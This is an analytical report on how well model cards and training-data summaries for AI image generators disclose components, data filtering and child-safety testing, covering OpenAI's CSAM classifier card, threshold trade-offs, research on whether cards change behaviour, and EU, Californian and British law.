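Mamirov and colleagues modelled this analysis on a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues of about 32,000 Hugging Face cards. They cite it as evidence that Hugging Face is representative of AI documentation in general. This is doubtful for image generators, because Midjourney and OpenAI offer theirs as hosted services and publish any documents on their own sites. The 2024 study also predates all of today's leading generators.

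In a second test, Mamirov and colleagues used software to search for public documents on 50 models, and three language models voted on how complete the documents were. Tests of child safety were worth 4 points out of 100, and the 50 models together lost 116 of a possible 200 points (58%). The scale suits language models better than image generators, because it deducts points for missing tests of deception and sycophancy. It assigns only one point to a model's dependencies, where a developer might name a borrowed text encoder.

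Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including many about training data and business practices. The companies averaged 41 points, down 17 from the year before, but several indicators had become stricter, so companies didn't necessarily disclose that much less. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but Alibaba, which makes Qwen-Image, scored only 26.

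Training data was again one of the weakest areas. Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, xAI and two other companies earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes naming its components. The researchers had to gather the information on Midjourney, xAI and Alibaba themselves, so they may have missed some disclosures.

The index is less informative about image generators than these results suggest. Midjourney V7 was the only dedicated image generator it scored, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index assessed Gemini 2.5 for Google and o3 for OpenAI, rather than Imagen or ChatGPT Images. Midjourney's score of 14 also predates its training-data summary. At the time, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* described Midjourney and xAI as sharing no information about their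 data, risks or safeguards.

Two results for xAI, both from December 2025, show how much a score depends on the questions. Mamirov and colleagues scored the company at about 80%, among the best, while it tied with Midjourney for last place in the index. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's card for the language model Grok 4.1 covers at length. The index covered the older Grok 3 and included many more questions about data. Neither result covers xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, which had no card when Kale and colleagues looked for one.

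### Cards from Google, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs

The table uses the same short list to compare three image-model cards: the Imagen 4 card, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), and the card for the open-weight FLUX.2 dev.

| | Imagen 4 (May 2025) | MAI-Image-2.6 (September 2026) | FLUX.2 dev (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components named | Gemini for captions, SynthID for watermarks; no text encoder | No text encoder or filters | Outside filters from Hive and Microsoft; no entry for the text encoder |
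| Data sources | "Images, text, and associated annotations" | Subjects such as people and natural scenes; link to a separate summary | None listed |
| Data filtering | Removal of unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated images | Mentioned without details | Removal of known CSAM |
| Filter recall | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Child safety | Tests mentioned, no results | Not mentioned | Data filtering with the Internet Watch Foundation |

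Of the three developers, only Black Forest Labs names an outside organisation that a reader could ask about the data filtering.

Google and Microsoft are much more precise about quality than about safety. Google says it compared the speed of Imagen 4 and its rivals using the median of 1,600 prompts for models with an API and ten images for those without. On safety, it reports only that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3. It also writes that its safeguards "may include production filtering", which leaves a deployer unsure whether a given service has a filter.

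Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (March 2026) has a table of human preference scores with margins of error, such as 1201 ± 12 for photorealistic pictures. Microsoft's red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm. The card reports that the team's findings "decreased significantly" after several rounds of fixes, but it doesn't name the categories or give the number of successful attacks.

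In its March card, Microsoft said only that MAI-Image-2 was similar in safety to "comparable image generation models", which it didn't name. Six months later, it described the safety of MAI-Image-2.6 as "broadly consistent with the prior model version". Without a stated baseline, these comparisons could be true whether the models are very safe or dangerous.

The MAI-Image-2.6 card also shows signs of hurried editing. One of its two links to a training-data summary leads to the summary for MAI-Image-2.5. A closing note says the card will be updated "as training completes", but the card's dates show that training ended in July and the model came out in August. Both slips are minor, but a reviewer who followed the wrong link could attribute the older model's data to the newer one.

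### Parents and borrowed results

The cards for Google's newer image generators, which belong to its Gemini family, are better at identifying the parent model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base and refers readers to its card for the architecture. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* does the same with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* relies on the Gemini 3 Flash card for some safety details.

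A parent's card can't show what the image version learned from any further training, though, or how often it makes unsafe pictures.

Microsoft's *MAI Image 2e Model Card* refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card for the safety evaluation and gives no separate safety result for the new version. Microsoft describes MAI-Image-2e as four times more efficient than the original, so the two versions differ in some way.

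The counts above don't measure whether parent-model entries are correct, and some entries are hard to interpret. Microsoft wrote "N/A" for dependencies in the MAI-Image-2 card and in its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026). This could mean that the model has no parent or that the information isn't available. It is also unclear whether Microsoft would list a borrowed text encoder as a dependency.

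In a training-data summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) wrote "None" in the same field. The previous generation, FLUX.2, used a text encoder from Mistral. Perhaps the company trained its own encoder for FLUX 3, or perhaps it thinks the field covers only models that it fine-tuned. The second reading would exclude outside models used without fine-tuning, which are the components a reviewer most needs to trace.

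### Empty fields and empty words

Some developers and hosts mark what is missing from their cards. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, a card for a small FLUX.2 model, lists the amount of data and the collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed". This doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know about the data, but it makes the omission clear. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, advises developers to state explicitly when a field doesn't apply or they have no information for it.

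Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) follows a European template with specific questions, but many of the answers are too general to use.

| What the template asks for | Midjourney's answer |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online" |
| Names of the web crawlers | "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations" |
| Most relevant website domains | ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites" |
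| Other data sources | Datasets "acquired through its business operations" |

A yes-or-no audit would count all four fields as complete. The tick boxes are more informative because they don't allow vague answers. They show that Midjourney trained on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, and that it used licensed data, synthetic data and its users' prompts.

Even tick-box answers can be unclear. Midjourney ticked "less than 1 billion tokens" for text, which it says includes image captions. A token is a word or part of a word, so captions for more than a billion images should total more than a billion tokens. Midjourney may have counted most captions as image data or left many images without captions, but it doesn't explain this in the summary.

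Its entry on illegal content mentions filtering to remove "certain data with known risk of containing" CSAM. It doesn't mention fingerprint lists, so the filtering could be no more than a short list of blocked websites.

### Grading the words

Researchers can catch vague answers if they grade what an entry contains instead of counting whether it exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assess the European summaries in this way. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies the method and gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. These are some of its grades for image generators in December 2026:

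| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bria, Fibo | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe, Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.3 | B | C |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Image | C | D+ |
| ByteDance, Seedream 5.0 Pro | C | D |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

The Getty Images generator is based on Bria's model, whose high grades are further evidence that developers with licensed data disclose more. Getty Images could fill much of the gap in its own card by linking to the training-data summary that Hugging Face has published for SmolLM3-3B, the generator's text encoder. That summary earned a B+ on both measures.

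An overall grade can still obscure a largely incomplete section. In AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), which grades one of Microsoft's summaries, the section on data processing scored only 17% for completeness, but its transparency score was 75% because it got full marks for clarity, consistency and correctness. A safety reviewer would look in that section for the developer's measures against illegal content, so the completeness mark matters more than the average. The grades cover only training data, so a developer could earn an A+ without testing its generator.

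Early in 2026, only four developers had published one of these summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. By December the lab had found 80. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't seem to have one, including Veo 3.1 and four versions of FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) is a general page that describes the data for the whole FLUX family together, in broad categories such as "usage data" and "synthetic data".

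Sora 2 is also listed as missing a training-data summary, although it was one of only two generators whose cards covered CSAM in the audit by Kale and colleagues. Midjourney has a training-data summary but no card. A reviewer comparing the two would have safety tests only for Sora 2 and a rough account of the training data only for Midjourney.

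## Whether cards change what developers and reviewers do

A complete and accurate card makes no difference if nobody acts on it. The clearest recent case to examine is the model card OpenAI published in November 2026 for a single safety component, a classifier that detects possible CSAM in images. OpenAI offered the classifier free to organisations it approves. Platforms need such a classifier to find newly made images, which fingerprint lists can't match. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

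### What OpenAI's card contains

The classifier estimates how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier is the first widely available tool to also give a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI built it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Rodriguez and colleagues say the partnership let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

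The card describes the model's architecture and has sections on most of what a deployer would ask about a filter, including its category definitions, the make-up of the dataset, test results, intended uses and known limitations. OpenAI also explains how it selected the version it launched. Most of these sections are blank in the card for Stable Diffusion's output filter.

The most important result is a large gap between racial groups. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups in the card. ROOST also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children.

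Chance is unlikely to explain the racial gap. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 test images, and even with 31, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 78%, still below the next-lowest group. Possible causes include too few images of Black children in the training data, or some other difference in the images tagged as Black, such as the children's ages. Results for combinations of age and race would help separate these explanations.

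Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They caution that US racial categories don't measure what a child looks like, and that a classifier trained on other data, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably performs differently. They expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar biases, but outsiders can't check because the other developers publish no cards. A platform shouldn't assume that a rival classifier is fairer just because its maker hasn't reported a gap.

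### Why a threshold needs more than recall

A platform has to choose the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer. It can't choose this score from recall alone, because almost all the images on an ordinary service are harmless, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and one image in 10,000 violates the policy. These are invented figures, but they are flattering ones for a filter. The formula for precision used earlier gives

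$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 8\%$$

so about 11 of every 12 flagged images are harmless. On a test set where half the images violated the policy, the same filter's precision would be 99.9%, which helps to explain why OpenAI cautions in its card that precision can look very different on live traffic.

The table shows what three thresholds might mean for a platform that receives 10 million images, 1,000 of them violating. The recall and false-positive rates are again invented.

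| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violating images found | False alarms | Precision | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% | 425 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 700 | 1,000 | 41% | 14 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 50 more violating images but takes 334 more hours of review. A large company might accept that, while a start-up with one part-time reviewer might have to choose the high threshold and look for another way to find the 300 images it would miss. Both would need the review hours as well as the recall column to choose sensibly.

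### What a platform can now decide

Rodriguez and colleagues write that OpenAI's card contains substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, which a platform can combine with an estimate of how common abuse images are on its service. Before switching the classifier on, the platform can then work out roughly how many reviewers it will need.

The results by group can also help a team decide how to compensate for the classifier's weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that a team that knows its classifier is weak on some kinds of images can add other safeguards, send those images for human review, or change the platform to rely less on automatic detection.

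None of these options is easy to apply to the gap in OpenAI's card. To lower the threshold only for images of Black children, a platform would first need software to guess each child's race, and that software would also make mistakes. The platform could lower the threshold for every image, but that would cause many more false alarms. Or it could add a second classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists two, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API.

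How much a second classifier would help depends on whether it misses the same images. If it also missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, the pair would miss about 15% if their errors were independent, but still 38.7% if they missed exactly the same images.

The card also notes that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. This is useful to companies that run video generators, which might otherwise check a few frames from each clip and assume that the published recall applies. Thorn and Google both offer tools that cover video.

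OpenAI's documentation for its general moderation model includes a similar detail that can prevent a bad mistake. The model's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in that category. A developer who hadn't read the documentation could easily think the model had checked the image and found it safe. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this model at all, and directs approved organisations to the new classifier.

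OpenAI also warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the general model, so any rule based on its scores may need recalibrating. The CSAM classifier's name in the API, "omni-moderation-csam-latest", suggests that it may change too. If it does, a platform that chose its threshold from the November card would need to know about the change and have new figures.

### Which results carry over to another service

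Some of the launch figures are less useful to a platform than they seem. OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because a tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags has $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times the precision. The reduction in flags is a good result, since it would nearly halve the reviewers' work. But the figures are weak evidence about recall, because both tools could be missing the same abusive images.

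Three companies also tried the classifier before the launch, and each reported a different kind of figure.

| Company | Result | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a strict threshold | How many images it missed |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag | How many of the other cases contained abuse |
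| SafetyKit | Found 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one category | How many harmless drawings it flagged |

The figures for fal (72%), invideo AI (25%) and SafetyKit (90%) can't be used to rank how well the classifier works for each company. fal's figure is the most useful for planning because it comes from live use, although another platform would get a different figure if abuse images were rarer there.

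In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which CSAM classifiers still lack. Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote the position paper by Kale and colleagues, is leading a study that ROOST has begun on how accurate the available detection tools are. Until the results are published, a platform can see that OpenAI's classifier has a serious weakness, but not whether it is still the best available.

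As of early December, OpenAI's card had been out for less than three weeks, so it is too early to tell whether it has changed any platform's decisions. Reviewers did react quickly. Within eight days, Rodriguez and colleagues had found the racial gap in the card and publicly asked OpenAI to address it. They couldn't have done this from a claim of "industry-leading accuracy". Their praise for the card isn't fully independent, because one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST.

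### Whether writing a card changes the developer

Supporters of model cards hope that the cards also influence the developers who write them. A developer who has to fill in a field for excluded uses may think about those uses for the first time. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) explored this idea in a qualitative study, *Using Model Cards for Ethical Reflection*. Qualitative research can show what a template leads developers to think about, but it can't measure how often this changes the model they release.

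In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) describes a small experiment in which engineers thought aloud while working with an unfamiliar dataset. Only some of them had a datasheet, and it helped them notice ethical problems in the data. This comparison makes the result more convincing than interviews alone would. However, engineers who notice a problem in a research session might not delay a product because of one.

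A card can also put pressure on developers who haven't written one. Coop, ROOST's free tool for reviewing flagged content, shows a model card for every outside classifier it connects to, even if all the fields are empty. ROOST did this to nudge developers towards publishing. A safety team choosing between classifiers in Coop would see a full card from OpenAI next to blank ones, which might embarrass the other suppliers into filling in theirs. ROOST hasn't yet reported that any supplier has done so.

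### How people read cards

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues studied readers of model cards by interviewing 30 people. They first interviewed experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then analysts who used models at work but were not experts. Participants thought aloud while using ordinary cards and interactive ones, which let them try the model on their own examples.

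The study concluded that non-experts need careful design and interactivity to navigate a card, and that plain wording, visual cues and warnings help them. Many deployers of image generators are more like the analysts than the experts. A small company that adds a picture tool to its website may have nobody who can interpret a table of recall at different thresholds. An interactive card could let the company enter how many images it handles and how many reviewers it has, then calculate the likely workload.

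The study used language models and recorded how people understood and reacted to the cards. It didn't test whether readers of interactive cards made better decisions. Interactivity also has a limit for the riskiest components, since developers can't let the public test a CSAM classifier on sample images.

### Whether cards attract users

Developers would have a commercial reason to write good cards if cards brought them more users. Tech Policy Press says this incentive made cards standard in the rest of machine learning, where hundreds of similar models compete and developers choose the ones they can get reliable information about. Platforms that need a CSAM classifier have only a handful of options, so they can't easily reject a supplier that discloses nothing. Suppliers also fear that admitting weaknesses will bring criticism or lawsuits, and each has a reason to wait for another to disclose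 first.

In a 2024 study of Hugging Face model cards, Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect how much people use a model. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, then tracked the models' weekly downloads. Adding a card was moderately correlated with a rise in downloads. With only 42 models, the size of any effect is uncertain, and it may differ for less popular models.

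Even a large effect on downloads would show only that cards make models more popular. A good card should deter people whose intended use the developer has excluded, so fewer downloads are sometimes the better outcome for a safety review. If a card with a clear warning about deployment raised downloads, more people may have found the model and ignored the warning.

### Whether publishing error gaps leads developers to fix them

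The best evidence that disclosure changes products comes from audits of face analysis. Rodriguez and colleagues cite this field as a reason to expect that publishing the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier will help close it. The research on gender classifiers that inspired the original model card proposal named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii as companies whose classifiers had high error rates for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what the companies had done since.

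All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. On the same set of 1,270 faces, their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, both far higher than the rates for most of the named companies' updated products.

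This looks like a strong effect of public naming, since ordinary progress can't easily explain a fall this large at all three named companies within seven months. But the first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos on these faces, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, and may have improved more on faces like those in the test than on faces in general.

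The result also came from an outside audit, which puts more pressure on a company than a card does. The auditors chose the test, published a comparison between competitors, and could repeat the test to see who had improved. OpenAI chose its own test and is the only supplier with published figures, so it could look worse than rivals that may have a larger gap. Outsiders also can't rerun its test. If OpenAI reports next year that recall for images tagged as Black has risen to 80%, readers will want to know whether it used the same test set.

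### Evidence on safety outcomes

These studies looked at what developers and readers thought about, how many people downloaded a model, and how accurate some products became. None measured a safety outcome, such as how many unsafe images users saw or how many risky releases a developer cancelled, and none observed people doing a safety review of an image generator.

Public statistics can't easily fill this gap. According to Kale and colleagues, NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports about AI-generated material and child exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. ROOST cautions that figures like these reflect how much abuse platforms detect and report, not how much occurs. If OpenAI's card helped hundreds of small platforms set up detection properly, the number of reports would probably rise, and the card would appear to have made things worse.

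An experiment could measure the effect on reviewers more directly. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same generator with the same hidden faults, such as an output filter that ignores violence or a text encoder whose developer forbids deployment. One group would get an ordinary card and the other a component-level card. The researchers would then count how many reviewers found each fault and, more importantly, how many refused to approve the release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 40% to 60%, they would need about

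$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

reviewers in each group. That is many more people than Crisan and colleagues interviewed, and qualified safety reviewers are scarce, but a regulator or a large auditing firm could probably recruit them.

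## What the law requires and who may read it

No law in force in December 2026 requires a component-level card. The European Union comes closest by requiring developers of many image generators to keep technical documentation, but little of it describes separate components, and regulators see most of it only on request. California requires a public description of training data. Three other American laws, one in force and two about to take effect, deal with catastrophic risks. Britain has created a way to authorise tests that would otherwise be crimes.

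### When an image generator is a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act requires documentation for "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can either generate language or generate images or video from text.

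A common estimate of the training compute for a network like a denoiser is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of image patches the network processes in training. Suppose a denoiser with 20 billion parameters, the size of Qwen-Image's, trains once on five billion images of 1,000 patches each (invented figures). The result is $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, six times the threshold. A generator with two billion parameters and the same training would fall below it.

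The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only enlarges images or fills in damaged parts doesn't count, even if its training took $10^{24}$ FLOP, because its tasks are too narrow. An autoencoder, a safety classifier or a watermark encoder probably doesn't count either, for the same reason. The Act's documentation duties therefore probably don't apply separately to output filters, which already have some of the emptiest cards. A text encoder might count on its own if it is a large language model such as Qwen2.5-VL.

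### What regulators and customers receive

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep documentation for regulators, give a shorter set to companies that build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 53*, gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes made by the Digital Omnibus, that month's amending law. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* also notes that the core duties and dates for general-purpose models are unchanged.

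Developers can use a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, to meet the first two duties. It marks who may receive each entry. The form is part of a voluntary code of practice. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) introduce the code's transparency chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Entry | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model |
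|---|---|---|
| Name, version and release date | Yes | Yes |
| File hash or other proof of authenticity | Yes | No |
| Models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes |
| General account of data cleaning | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Checks for CSAM and other unsuitable data | Yes | No |
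| Methods for addressing bias in the data | Yes | No |
| Instructions for integrating the model | No | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | No field | No field |

A company that builds a children's drawing app on another company's generator would therefore not learn from its part of the form what the developer did to keep CSAM out of the training data. Regulators could see that entry only if they requested it, gave a legal basis, and showed that they strictly needed it. An accurate answer could stay on file for years without anyone outside the developer reading it.

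The form's lack of a field for safety tests is surprising, because Article 53 says the documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation. But the form follows the Act's annexes, which list the minimum contents. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers information for companies that build on a model, mentions training and testing data but not test results. For regulators, the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires a detailed account of evaluations only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers of those models must also explain, where applicable, how the software components feed into each other. The generator in the example above would need about 17 times as much training compute to reach that level.

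Under the code, downstream companies can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a developer that has signed must normally answer within 14 days. A deployer could ask for a filter's recall, for example, though the developer might object that the figure is a trade secret. Signatories must also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, which would help an auditor work out what a developer knew at the time. The code only encourages them to consider publishing any of this documentation. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not the one on transparency, so it has to show in some other way that it meets Article 53.

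### What the public receives

The public summary follows a separate template, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. It covers data sources and, in general terms, the removal of illegal content. For web data, it calls for most developers to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Midjourney's answer names no domains.

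Regulators can now act on answers like this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission would enforce the duties, with fines if necessary, from 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That includes Imagen 4 if Google put it on the EU market when it published the card in May 2025. Alibaba released Qwen-Image two days after the duties began, so that model doesn't get the extra time.

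Alibaba may still have to document very little for Qwen-Image, because models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation for regulators and downstream companies unless they pose systemic risk. Their developers must publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption is based on the assumption that openness provides transparency. This holds for some entries, such as the names of the components, because anyone can inspect the files, but nobody can determine a data filter's recall from a model's parameters. The licence for Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, "qwen-research", would probably not qualify if it limits use to research, so Alibaba might have to document this newer model more fully than Qwen-Image.

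### Who answers for a borrowed component

FLUX.2 combines a Mistral language model, which serves as the text encoder, with Black Forest Labs' denoiser. Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. If both models are general-purpose, Mistral has to document the language model and Black Forest Labs has to document the generator. The Act doesn't clearly require either company to explain how the encoder affects the images.

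The form's "model dependencies" field should help but probably doesn't. Developers have to list earlier general-purpose models only if the new model is "the result of a modification or fine-tuning" of them, and otherwise write "N/A". A developer that attaches a frozen encoder to a new denoiser could argue that it hasn't modified anything. This wording may explain why Microsoft and Black Forest Labs entered "N/A" and "None" for their generators.

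A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it then needs to document only its changes. For the example generator, the threshold would be $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Training a small adapter takes a tiny fraction of this, so the hundreds of thousands of adapters on hosting sites fall outside the documentation rules.

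Responsibility can also shift when a component comes from outside the EU. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if someone builds a model into a European product, the original developer remains the provider unless the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If the developer has excluded it, the company that builds the model into its product takes on the provider's duties and may have to document training it knows nothing about.

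The Act, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a "high-risk" system and its suppliers of models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. High-risk systems are those in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, so most image generators don't qualify. The rules for such systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they exempt free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

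### The ban on sexual deepfakes and CSAM

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited companies from offering AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban covers systems built for the purpose, as well as any system for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

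This rule may affect safety testing more than Article 53 does, although it doesn't require documentation. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A developer that has never measured its filter's recall on photographs of real people would find this hard to demonstrate. No law requires the recall entry, but a company under investigation would want to have filled it in.

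How the ban applies to open-weight models is less clear. Running FLUX.2 dev without its filters takes little skill. If regulators don't consider removing the filters a "significant technical modification", a removable filter won't be enough, and the developer will need safeguards inside the model. If they do, a developer could comply by supplying a filter that many users will delete. The recitals mention open-source releases only in connection with correcting problems after release, where the measures must be reasonable for how the developer distributes the system.

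There is little guidance to settle this. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans. The digital-rights group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and should have used the Act's own process for reviewing prohibitions. The bans weren't in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament added them in March 2026, two months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

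### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers small image generators that the EU rules and the frontier laws do not. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post a summary of its training data, if the system was released or substantially changed after the start of 2022. The statute lists 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also describe any data cleaning and its purpose, but not how well it worked.

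The law is much weaker on components. It covers data "used by the developer" to train the system, so a company that downloads a ready-made text encoder could argue that the encoder's training data isn't covered because someone else used it. The summary also doesn't have to match datasets to components, so a reader might not learn which images trained the denoiser and which trained the autoencoder.

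Developers have mostly complied in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short summaries that describe broad kinds of data instead of listing individual datasets. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the number of data points. It sets no penalty of its own, so to enforce it the state would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair business practices.

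xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Besides its trade-secret argument, which it presents as a taking of property without compensation, the company claims that California is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak. In March 2026, the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The free-speech claim matters more for model cards in general. A win on trade secrets might protect only the data sources, whereas a broad win on free speech could give developers a way to challenge required entries of any kind, including ones with no commercial value.

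### Whether the frontier laws reach image generators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a "frontier" model. The threshold for a frontier model is $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, about 170 times what the example generator used. Further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws aimed at large frontier developers, and both take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

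A separate denoiser is therefore very unlikely to qualify, but an image generator built from a large language model might, because SB 53 counts the original training as well as any later fine-tuning. For example, if Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold, Gemini 3 Pro Image would too. Google doesn't publish the compute, so outsiders can't check whether Gemini 3 Pro did.

Even then, a reviewer would learn little about most harmful pictures from the disclosures the law requires. SB 53's report covers the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and types of output. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Sexual deepfakes and CSAM don't fit this definition, however many victims they have.

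Biological weapons fit it, which makes OpenAI's monitor for dangerous biological images the image safeguard most relevant to these laws. But SB 53 requires only a summary of the risk assessment, and a developer might satisfy that by calling the monitor's recall "comparable" without giving the numbers. The Illinois audits could be more useful if auditors see those numbers. SB 53 handles secrecy well. A developer that redacts its published documents must keep the full version for five years and, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

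### Authorised testing in Britain

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets British ministers create a legal defence for authorised CSAM testers. The defence wouldn't require developers to submit to a test or publish the results, but it could still improve model cards. A developer could name the authorised tester and the model version tested, and a reader could ask the tester to confirm this.

The EU's new ban has a similar exception. The ban doesn't apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and the recitals include red-teaming and evaluation among the legitimate uses. But the defence depends on each country's criminal law, so a test that is lawful in one member state might be a crime in another.

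### What regulators wanted to know about Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used xAI's Grok on the social network X to digitally undress women and children in photographs. Investigations began within weeks, and several examined what the companies had assessed before launch.

| Authority | Step in early 2026 | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents, then opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act | Internal records on Grok, and whether X assessed the risks and reported them before launch |
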